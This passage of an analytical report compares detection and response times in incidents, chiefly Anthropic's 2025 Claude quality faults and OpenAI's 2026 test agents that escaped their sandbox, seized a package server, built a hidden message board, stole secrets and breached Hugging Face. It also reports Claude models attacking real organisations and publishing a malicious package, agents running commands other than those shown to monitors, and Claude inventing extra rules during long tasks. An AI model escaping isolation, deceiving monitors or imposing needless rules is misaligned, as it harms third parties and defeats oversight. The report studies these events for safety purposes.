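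The remaining fault also affected the choice of the next token. In December 2024 engineers found that the Google chips occasionally dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit, so they could produce different top tokens. In late August 2025 Anthropic released new code that fixed the rounding and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

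| Fault | Onset (2025) | Share affected | First user reports | Recognition | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% at the peak | Early August | Late August or early September | Fix released from 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own service by 16 September |
| Nonsensical tokens | 25 August | Unpublished | Unpublished | By 29 August for Opus 4.1, by 2 September for Sonnet 4 | 28 August for Opus 4.1, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
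| Dropped tokens | 25 or 26 August | Unpublished | Unpublished | By 4 September for Haiku 3.5, by 12 September for Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Anthropic's two accounts differ on when it recognized the misrouting. The postmortem says that growing complaints led it to open an investigation by late August. In Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its public status page, the company wrote on 9 September that it had opened an incident "last week", which would be the first week of September. If "late August" means the 21st at the earliest, and staff must have recognized the problem by the time they released the fix on 4 September, then in days

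$$16 \le D \le 30, \qquad 0 \le R \le 14, \qquad D + R = 30.$$

Detection therefore took longer than the response, at least if the response is counted only up to the first release of the fix. The fix took another 12 days to reach all of Anthropic's own service, so the last users had the fault for 42 days. The problem was already marked as resolved on the status page on 9 September.

### How the faults hid one another

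Anthropic noticed one part of the trouble fairly quickly. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) reproduces a notice that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August, a period Willison puts at 56.5 hours in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. The dates and models match those of the fault that produced nonsensical tokens. Anthropic blamed a software update, which it had since rolled back for Opus 4.1 and was still rolling back for Opus 4. It closed the incident early on 30 August, but the same fault kept affecting Sonnet 4 until 2 September, and the misrouting peaked the day after the incident closed.

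Engineers usually look for a faulty release by comparing the date complaints began with the dates of recent changes. That was hard here because complaints began in early August, two more faults appeared around 25 August, and a traffic change that nobody considered risky caused a surge in complaints on 29 August. Anthropic saw the surge but did not immediately connect it to that change.

Overlapping faults also make it harder to tell whether a fix has worked. When engineers remove one of three faults, people affected by the other two keep complaining, and the fix can appear to have failed. The symptoms also varied between models and hardware, which added to the difficulty. One user might see Thai words and another a subtly worse program, while a third who sent the same request got a normal answer. Anthropic wrote that the result looked like random, inconsistent degradation.

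### Why monitoring and testing missed the faults

Claude's servers kept answering throughout. Anthropic notices much sooner when requests fail. In June 2026 about 10% of requests to several models began returning errors at 17:23 UTC, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) shows that the company announced an investigation six minutes later. On 31 August 2025 a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, but those requests still returned answers, and software cannot easily distinguish a mediocre answer from a good one.

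Complaints were an unreliable warning of faults. Willison remarked that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded. Investigating every one would waste a lot of time, so Anthropic had some reason to wait for the complaints to persist. It may have waited too long, but the early reports concerned a fault that affected fewer than one in a hundred requests to one model.

Anthropic tries releases by hand, tests them on benchmarks (fixed sets of problems), and gives them to a small group of users first, but none of this caught the faults. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, it may write a syntax error in a program, see the error when it runs the program, and correct it. The benchmark then records a success, even though a user would have waited longer and might have seen something strange.

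Engineers also had trouble examining the bad answers because Anthropic's privacy rules limit when staff can read conversations, particularly ones that users have not submitted as feedback. The rules protect users, but they left engineers with descriptions of bad answers when reproducing a fault required the answers themselves.

### How many answers it takes to notice

Suppose that 5% of answers normally fail and that a fault spoils another 1% of answers that would have been good, raising the failure rate to 6%. To find out whether a new version has such a fault, engineers grade $n$ answers from the old version and $n$ from the new one, then compare the failure rates.

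Both rates vary by chance, so engineers have to decide how often they can tolerate being wrong. A common choice is to accept a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed, and to catch a real fault 80% of the time. On the usual bell-curve approximation, those choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation). The number of answers needed from each version is then

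$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.06 \times 0.94\right]}{(0.06 - 0.05)^2} \approx 8{,}100,$$

or about 16,000 in total. Catching the fault 95% of the time would take about 13,500 from each version.

The calculation assumes that graders make no mistakes, that both versions face the same mix of questions, and that each answer fails independently of the others. The last assumption fails for misrouted conversations because their bad answers came in runs, so a sample of whole conversations would have to be larger. Giving both versions identical questions can considerably reduce the required sample size if they tend to fail on the same ones.

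The number of answers needed to detect a fault is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the two versions' rates of bad answers, so halving the share of spoiled answers roughly quadruples the number needed. In early August, when 0.8% of answers were misrouted, engineers would have needed about 12,500 answers from each version, even if every misrouted answer was bad. In the worst hour, when 16% were misrouted, about 65 from each would have been enough on the same assumption. If only a tenth of the misrouted answers in that hour were bad, engineers would have needed about 3,300 from each, which is still not many for a company with millions of users.

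Sample size therefore explains why Anthropic could miss the misrouting in early August, but not really why Anthropic still missed it at the end of the month. By then the bigger problem was probably where the tests ran. If engineers send tests straight to a correctly configured server, they cannot see that live traffic is going to the wrong one, however many answers they grade. After the faults, Anthropic promised to run its quality tests continuously on the live service and to develop tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones.

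Outsiders have also tried to measure Claude's quality, including a company called MarginLab, which gives Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, 50 benchmark tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a single day's success rate has to move by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. Over four weeks, or 1,400 tasks, the threshold falls to 2.3 points. The tracker's developer wrote on Hacker News that the daily figures were not very useful, and that the tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at Anthropic's normal prices. At that rate, 16,000 tasks would cost roughly $30,000 to $50,000, which Anthropic could pay far more easily than a volunteer project could.

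The tracker's history also shows how easily people can blame a fall in quality on the wrong cause. In early 2026, a user called qwesr123 pointed out in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that the tracker showed a significant fall of about 4% over the previous month. A member of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that a fault introduced on 26 January had been rolled back on 28 January, as soon as the team found it. But to lower a month's average by 4%, a two-day fault would have had to cut Claude's success by about 60% on those days. Most of the fall must have had another cause, possibly chance. One of the creators of SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, advised running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

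### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Users of Claude Code began complaining again in March 2026. On 23 April Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) blamed three changes to the tool, which had overlapped much as the server faults had the year before:

| Change | Onset (2026) | Share affected | First user reports | Recognition | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude thought for less time by default | 4 March | Most users, who kept the default | Soon after the change | By 7 April | 7 April |
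| Claude lost its earlier reasoning | 26 March | Unpublished; sessions left idle for over an hour | Unpublished | By 10 April | 10 April |
| New instructions limited the length of answers | 16 April | Unpublished | Unpublished | By 20 April | 20 April |

Anthropic made the change of 4 March on purpose, because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests suggested that less thinking would make answers only slightly worse, but users disagreed. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, and restored the old default after 34 days. It knew what it had changed, so it probably spent most of that time deciding whether the users were right. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a post of 6 March in which Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, was already telling users how to change the setting.

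A bug caused the lost reasoning. Claude normally keeps a record of its reasoning, including its reasons for making edits. To save time and money, Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The code instead cleared it at every later step of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Staff had trouble reproducing it because of two unrelated experiments, one of which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug after 15 days.

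Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its AI reviewer. With access to all the relevant code, the newer model Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is promising for automated review, though Anthropic did not say how many harmless changes Opus 4.7 would also have flagged.

The length limits lasted only four days. They restricted Claude to 25 words between actions and usually to 100 in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Engineers then deleted the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, and one test showed that the limits had lowered performance by 3%. This time a test exposed the fault, but the engineers ran it because users had been complaining about something else for six weeks.

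### Did detection become faster?

Anthropic began looking into complaints sooner in 2026 than in 2025, when it had waited about three weeks. It started in early March, probably within days of the first reports and within weeks at most. It could also confirm immediately that its servers were working properly, perhaps because of the tests it promised after the 2025 faults, although Anthropic has not said so.

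Anthropic did not find the causes any faster in 2026, when 47 days passed between the first harmful change and the last fix, compared with 42 in 2025 on its own service. The three changes in 2026 lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. In 2025 the misrouting lasted 30 days before the fix began to go out, the nonsensical tokens up to 8, and the dropped tokens between 9 and 18 depending on the model. Three faults in each year are too few to show a trend. The January fault lasted two days, less than nearly all of these, but Anthropic has published too little about it to explain why.

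Although Anthropic started investigating early, it did not take the complaints at face value. It found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its staff could not at first reproduce the problems. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's replies. In its April account, Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples from users had made the fixes possible. It promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, to test every change to the tool's instructions, and to release risky changes gradually.

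Complaints about Claude were continuing in late November 2026. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that some users suspected Claude of sabotaging long machine-learning projects. Anthropic had placed hidden limits on some such work when it launched the model Fable 5 in June, to stop competitors from using Claude to build rival models. It withdrew the limits after two days and admitted that it should have told users. The company attributed other complaints to overcaution, saying that Claude makes up extra rules for itself during long tasks and keeps following them when they no longer help. Anthropic has seen this in two models and in its own work, but has not said when it began or when it will be fixed.

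## OpenAI's test agents, 2026: alerts in June, recognition in July

OpenAI had much clearer warnings in the summer of 2026 than Anthropic had in 2025, when its staff received only vague complaints that Claude's answers had got worse. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff that something was scanning the company's research network. The staff traced the scanning to AI agents in a security test and advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents in the same test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, OpenAI found out that its agents were probably responsible.

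### How a security test reached another company

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment it intended to isolate from the internet. It switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking so that it could measure their full ability. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more persistent model that OpenAI used only for research.

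Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 198 of them have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They turned a server that supplied them with software packages into a message board and also found ways to reach the internet through it.

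METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, later examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

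### Three warnings before the breach

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI has not said what the team did about it.

A month later, on 26 June, agents took administrator control of the package server. The alert about scanning came the next day. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

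That advice was more understandable than it now looks. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so network scanning was roughly what anyone would expect. OpenAI has not published what the on-call staff saw or how they reasoned, and responders did not find evidence of the takeover until 5 July. Like the unread e-mails at Knight Capital, the warning is easier to interpret in hindsight. But the responders had noticed agents getting around their isolation, the main protection in a test without the usual safeguards, and pausing would only have delayed some test results.

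The agents kept working until the package server failed under the load late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found the takeover. They took the server offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents reached the internet again.

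OpenAI had repaired the server without dealing with the agents' behaviour. The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it when the company repaired the server a week later. The research model had also trained during the weeks when agents could use the board and the internet, and OpenAI later found that probing of this kind had increased during one of the training runs that produced it. The agents therefore looked for another way out and found a flaw that the repair had not covered.

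| Point | Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | Around 26 May | An internal team saw disallowed internet access |
| Onset | 26 May, or 8 July for the Hugging Face breach alone | Agents reached the internet through the package server |
| Recognition | 19 July | Responders investigated a new alert and began stopping the test |
| Stop | 20 July for the test, 29 July for the last copy of the research model | OpenAI blocked the test, then shut down the model in stages |
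| Recovery | No date | Both companies had to rebuild servers and replace credentials |

### A stop in several layers

The alert of 19 July concerned a different attack, in which agents were breaking further into OpenAI's own systems. A monitoring tool picked up unusual activity at 12:03 UTC, just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in California. Responders began stopping the active test runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained full control of one of the machines the package server ran on.

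Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and closed 311 storage areas used for messages. OpenAI also blocked new runs of ExploitGym and cut most of the research environment's internet access. In the introduction to its report, OpenAI dates its first containment measures to 20 July, but its list of events shows that responders stopped runs on 19 July. This section uses 20 July because the block on new runs was completed that day.

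Ending the test did not end the use of the model, which could still run in other experiments. OpenAI shut the model down over the following nine days:

| What OpenAI stopped | Date | Days from 26 May | Days from 27 June | Days from 8 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, including new runs | 20 July | 55 | 23 | 12 |
| All work using the research model's family, as reported at the time | 23 July | 58 | 26 | 15 |
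| Training and use of the research model and models derived from it | 25 July | 60 | 28 | 17 |
| One more checkpoint, a saved copy from the same family | 29 July | 64 | 32 | 21 |

The report of 23 July was wrong, or at least incomplete, because six days later staff found another checkpoint in use. It was handling little traffic, which may be why they had missed it. An operator needs to know where every copy of a model is before it can say that the model is off. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests across the company by workload type, agent type or task, which staff apparently had no quick way to do in July.

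20 July is the best date to use for the stop when comparing this case with others. OpenAI describes no intrusions after that day, so the later steps seem to have guarded against a repeat. If the last checkpoint could have done the same damage, though, the risk continued for another nine days.

### When the failure began

Counting from 26 May gives an exposure of 55 days and treats the agents' repeated breaches of their limits as one failure. That date fits the definition of onset because the agents were already affecting the outside world that evening, when they used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. On this count, the first signal came at about the same time as the onset, so for nearly all of the 55 days someone at OpenAI had already seen the problem.

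The figure has two weaknesses. The exposure was interrupted from 5 July, when OpenAI took the server offline, until 7 July, when it resumed the tests. OpenAI also has no evidence that the agents' use of Hugging Face accounts in May was connected to the July breach.

26 May may be too late a starting date. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May to look for a file. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found wider probing from that date, including the compromise of two user accounts. OpenAI reviewed the findings and privately notified Hugging Face. Starting from 13 May would add 13 days to the count. It would also mean an outsider had found activity that OpenAI's published investigation had not fully described.

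Counting from 27 June, by which time an alert had reached people whose advice could have stopped the test, the problem lasted 23 days. It had started earlier, since agents had taken over the server the evening before. The 23-day figure is useful for checking risk models based on the assumption that an alert leads promptly to a shutdown.

Counting from 8 July gives 12 days and treats the breach as a new failure that began after a repair. That is reasonable for the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents used a different flaw. But it makes OpenAI look better by leaving out the May sighting, the June alert and the decision to resume.

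The date of recognition makes even more difference to how the time divides. With onset on 26 May and the stop on 20 July, the possible divisions in days are:

| Date taken as recognition | Detection time | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | 32 | 23 |
| 5 July | 40 | 15 |
| 19 July | 54 | 1 |

On 27 June staff knew what the agents were doing but did not think it was serious, so that date does not meet the definition. The case for 5 July is stronger, because responders understood that agents had taken over a server and acted within hours. However, they misidentified what had failed and thought repairing the server would be enough.

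The incident can be counted as two failures. The takeover of the server lasted almost exactly nine days, from the evening of 26 June to 5 July, and the second failure lasted from 8 to 20 July. For nearly all of both periods, staff did not know they had a serious problem, and they responded within about a day once they did. OpenAI's slowest step was therefore judging the warnings. In the GPT-4o case the year before, it had also gone ahead despite a warning from its own staff.

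### Hugging Face's weekend

Hugging Face ended the attack without help from OpenAI. Agents obtained the first secrets from its servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to OpenAI's list of events. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), puts the agents' last action at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after security staff had cut off their network access. The exposure therefore lasted about 58 hours. Some reports give four and a half days because they count from 9 July, when the agents were still preparing the attack elsewhere.

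The time of detection is less exact. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If that means detection came at some point on 11 July, then in hours

$$0 \le D \le 19, \qquad 38 \le R \le 58, \qquad D + R \approx 58.$$

The response would then have taken at least twice as long as detection. But the Journal may have counted from when software flagged the attack, before anyone at Hugging Face had understood it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* explains that AI tools had connected several weak signals and identified an attack, but the alert was not marked as critical and the on-call team was not paged immediately. Hugging Face said it lost valuable time as a result. Any hours between the alert and someone taking it seriously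 count as detection time.

Agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on Saturday. By 19:53 they had full control of a machine, and by 22:43 they had administrator access to several groups of servers. A response within three hours of the first command could have prevented most of the spread, but one on Sunday morning would have been too late.

Staff also had trouble analysing the attack because commercial AI models refused to process the logs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. It is unclear whether the refusals delayed stopping the attack or only the later investigation. Hugging Face has since changed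 its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

The agents' activity may also have been declining before Hugging Face cut them off. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but they could not determine why. If those runs had continued, Hugging Face might have needed longer to remove the agents.

OpenAI received its alert on 19 July, almost six days after the agents had left Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists this contact under 16 July.) On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had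 already replaced two of them after the attack, and from that the companies worked out that they were investigating the same incident.

### What the outside investigators could check

Almost everything known about how people at OpenAI responded comes from the company itself. Wijk and colleagues worked at its offices for six days, over three visits, and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the sighting in May and the alert of 19 July. Nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Their remit also excluded OpenAI's investigation and its plans for improvement, so they could not assess why the on-call staff had let the test continue.

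The investigation had other limits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, although they wrote that they had disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They also acknowledged considering that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and said this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

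These limits affect the account of OpenAI's response more than the dates of the attack. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own records, and its timeline agrees with OpenAI's about when the agents were inside. There is no comparable second account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June. OpenAI did publish the advice of 27 June, which is believable because it embarrasses the company, and conceded that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. It says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

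### Claude's intrusions, found months later

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, and Anthropic began checking its own security tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff searched the records of 141,006 test runs. On the first day they saw signs that Claude had reached the internet, and they stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the next day they had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

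Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review:

| Model | When it happened | When Anthropic noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Six to eight months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 or later | 24 July 2026 | Up to 114 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later | 24 July 2026 | Up to 114 days |
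| An internal research model | April 2026 or later | 24 July 2026 | Up to 114 days |

Anthropic found three incidents in July and dates the earliest to April, so at least one went unnoticed for 85 days or more. On 27 July, three days after finding the incidents, Anthropic told the two affected organisations it was initially able to reach. Neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic was slow to find the incidents because it had not looked for them. Once it did, searching the records took about a day. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so someone watching live would have had time to intervene. The quick search in July missed the January incident, however. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious as the four.

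None of these incidents has a response time, because the intrusions ended before anyone at Anthropic knew about them. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and PyPI's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour. By then 15 systems had installed it. Mythos 5 then worked on another package until its session timed out. The research model stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually carried on with the attack.

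Anthropic's account of the causes changed between July and September. It first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, saying that Claude had believed its targets were simulated. After a longer analysis, it concluded that Claude had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and it regretted relying so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. The dates in its account did not change, which suggests that an operator's early report is more reliable for timing than for explanation.

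On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another intrusion, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in this case the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

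OpenAI has responded by monitoring its agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It had already done this for some programming agents but much less for research tests. The monitors alert staff to signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to get around security. OpenAI claims its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

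A page that early would have been useful, because the agents reached the internet about 76 hours before they took Hugging Face's first secrets, and OpenAI could have prevented the breach by stopping the test at any point in that period. Even a page 24 hours before the breach would have left time to act.

Staff would still have had to act on the alert, which they did not do on 27 June. OpenAI has therefore also changed what happens after an alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

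If both targets are met, staff would decide to pause within about an hour of the flag, provided people can review such alerts that quickly. On 19 July they took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs. At Hugging Face, agents took 3 hours and 46 minutes to go from their first command to full control of a machine, so an hour would have been fast enough there. The targets exclude the time needed to carry out the pause, which will depend on the new tools for halting tests.

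The more important change is that agents must now be paused after a severe alert unless someone shows that the alert is false. In June they kept running because nobody had decided that they must stop. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so the new rule, read literally, would have required a pause. But the rule might not have applied, because OpenAI has not said whether network scanning during a hacking test would count as severe. Staff under pressure to finish a test could also classify real but expected behaviour as a false alarm.

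OpenAI's claim about its monitoring also deserves some caution, because the company made it after studying the incident in detail and has improved its methods for finding this kind of behaviour. It has not published how often the system raises false alarms. If the system pages staff several times a night, a 30-minute limit will either stop a lot of harmless research or lead them to dismiss alerts quickly.

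The agents' reasoning and records can also mislead a monitor. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small deceptions, in which an agent ran a different command from the one it appeared to run. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors use. These statements could both be true if the logs accurately recorded a misleading command.

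Anthropic tested its own monitors on the three incidents it had found in July. Monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards caught two of them but missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably and did not depend on a person responding to an alert.

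## The cases side by side, with evidence from larger samples

The seven failures lasted from 45 minutes to 55 days. The table lists them by exposure time. Clock times are New York time for Knight and Tay, Pacific time for Grok and UTC for CrowdStrike.

| Case | Onset | First signal | Recognition | Stop | Recovery | Detection time | Response time | Exposure time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
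| Knight Capital, 2012 | 1 August, 9:30 | 1 August, about 8:01 | 9:30 to about 9:35 | About 10:15 | 6 August, in part | 0–5 minutes | 40–45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 19 July, 04:09 | Not published | Not published | 05:27 | 30 July, about 99% | Not published | Not published | 78 minutes |
| Tay, 2016 | 23 March, 14:00 to 19:55 | Same period | Not published | 24 March, after midnight | From 24 March, in part | Not published | Not published | 4–10 hours |
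| Grok, 2025 | 7 July, about 23:00 | Not published | 8 July, morning | 8 July, about 15:00 | Not published | 7–13 hours | 3–9 hours | Up to 16 hours |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 24 April | Before 24 April | By 27 April | 29 April | Not published | About 3 days | About 2 days | About 5 days |
| Claude, 2025 | 5 August | Early August | Late August to 4 September | 16 September | Not published | 16–30 days | 12–26 days | 42 days |
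| OpenAI's test agents, 2026 | 26 May | About 26 May | 19 July | 20 July | Not published | 54 days | 1 day | 55 days |

Two rows depend on a choice of dates. The Claude row covers the misrouted requests. It runs until the fix had reached everyone on Anthropic's own service, to match the GPT-4o row, which runs to the end of the rollback. Stopping at the first release of the fix would give 30 days. The last row treats the agents' repeated breaches as one failure. Counting only from 8 July would give 12 days.

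The table doesn't show whether operators generally lose more time noticing failures or acting on them. Knight spent nearly all of its 45 minutes responding, whereas OpenAI let its agents run for 54 days before it recognized the problem, then stopped the test within about a day. xAI probably took longer to notice Grok's abuse than to end it, unless staff saw the posts before 7 am. For Claude, the ranges for noticing and acting overlap, and CrowdStrike and Microsoft never published when they recognized the problem.

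### Patterns and exceptions

People notice obvious failures sooner. The stock exchange called Knight within about five minutes, and Cloudflare's engineers were investigating its 2025 outage within about seven. xAI took hours to learn of Grok's abusive output, OpenAI took about three days to recognize GPT-4o's flattery, and Anthropic took more than two weeks to recognize Claude's degraded answers.

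OpenAI's test agents don't fit this order. In May, staff saw one of them using the internet without permission, and in June an alert led responders to the message board. The behaviour was visible but looked roughly normal in a hacking test. Visibility therefore helps only if the people watching can tell the failure from ordinary operation. A program can also catch a subtle fault fairly quickly if it measures the right thing, as OpenAI's monitoring did when an update to o4-mini began to produce more flagged content.

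People or automated systems had often given warnings that nobody acted on. Knight had e-mails, OpenAI had uneasy testers in 2025 and an alert in 2026, and Anthropic had complaints from early August. Cloudflare is an exception, because its engineers began work within four minutes of the first failed test.

Investigators also find old warnings partly because they look for them. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that monitoring systems had been found disconnected in earlier tests of OpenAI's models. Reuters could not establish whether this was related to the attack on Hugging Face. As with Knight's e-mails, it is also unclear how many similar warnings were not followed by a failure.

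Responses take longer when staff look for the cause before disconnecting a system. Knight's router traded for about 40 minutes while staff looked for it, and Cloudflare's engineers spent about two of their three hours on diagnosis. Engineers can often end an incident without repairing its cause. In a study of Microsoft's services, Chen and colleagues attributed 21.5% of serious generative-AI incidents to bugs in code, but engineers ended only 7.6% of the incidents by changing code. They more often rolled something back (15.2%) or improvised (22.4%), such as by temporarily limiting requests from a customer who was overloading the service.

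But acting without a diagnosis does not guarantee a lasting or quick stop. OpenAI took its compromised server offline on 5 July, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July. xAI could switch off Grok's public replies without knowing what had caused the abuse, but still took at least three hours to do so.

Recovery can be slow even after a quick stop. CrowdStrike's customers spent days repairing their computers after a 78-minute exposure, whereas Cloudflare could repair its own servers remotely. But owning the damaged machines does not always make recovery easy. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its own research network after the agents' attack. It also delayed training runs for its most advanced models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

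### Two studies of incidents at Microsoft

Seven failures are too few to show how long incidents usually last. Two studies of Microsoft's AI services cover many more incidents, but most were ordinary breakdowns.

Chen and colleagues used Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. They selected hundreds of thousands of incidents that involved a generative-AI service or had a word such as "GPT" in the title, and compared them with the same number from other cloud services. To study symptoms, causes and fixes, two researchers hand-labelled a smaller set of high-severity incidents that had detailed explanations. Their labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.9 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

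| Measure | Generative AI | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors detected | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among incidents that people detected | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors detected | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Incidents ended by improvised fixes | 22.4% | 54.7% |

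The monitors for generative AI missed more incidents and raised more false alarms than those for the other services. Weighted by who detected the incidents, the false-alarm rates were about 9.3% for generative AI and 3.9% for the other services. About nine in ten generative AI reports were still genuine, which is a reason to take an alert seriously. The false-alarm rate could be very different for a monitor that reads an AI agent's reasoning, which is a newer and harder task.

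The gap may be partly due to the services being new. Almost half (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many used monitors that engineers had adapted from older kinds of service. The figures end in February 2024, so the gap may have narrowed since.

Engineers ended incidents faster when a monitor had detected them. Monitors often attach a link to a troubleshooting guide, and their reports are more likely to reach the right team. Engineers had to redirect 14.3% of the incidents that people reported, compared with 9.3% of those that monitors reported. But monitors may also catch easier incidents, such as an expired password, for which someone has already written instructions. Adding monitors would not necessarily make other incidents as quick to fix.

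The average of 1.12 units includes many minor incidents that engineers left open because the harm was small. Low-severity incidents took the longest to mitigate. But they can't explain the whole difference from other cloud services, because generative-AI incidents took longer at every level of severity and with every type of fix.

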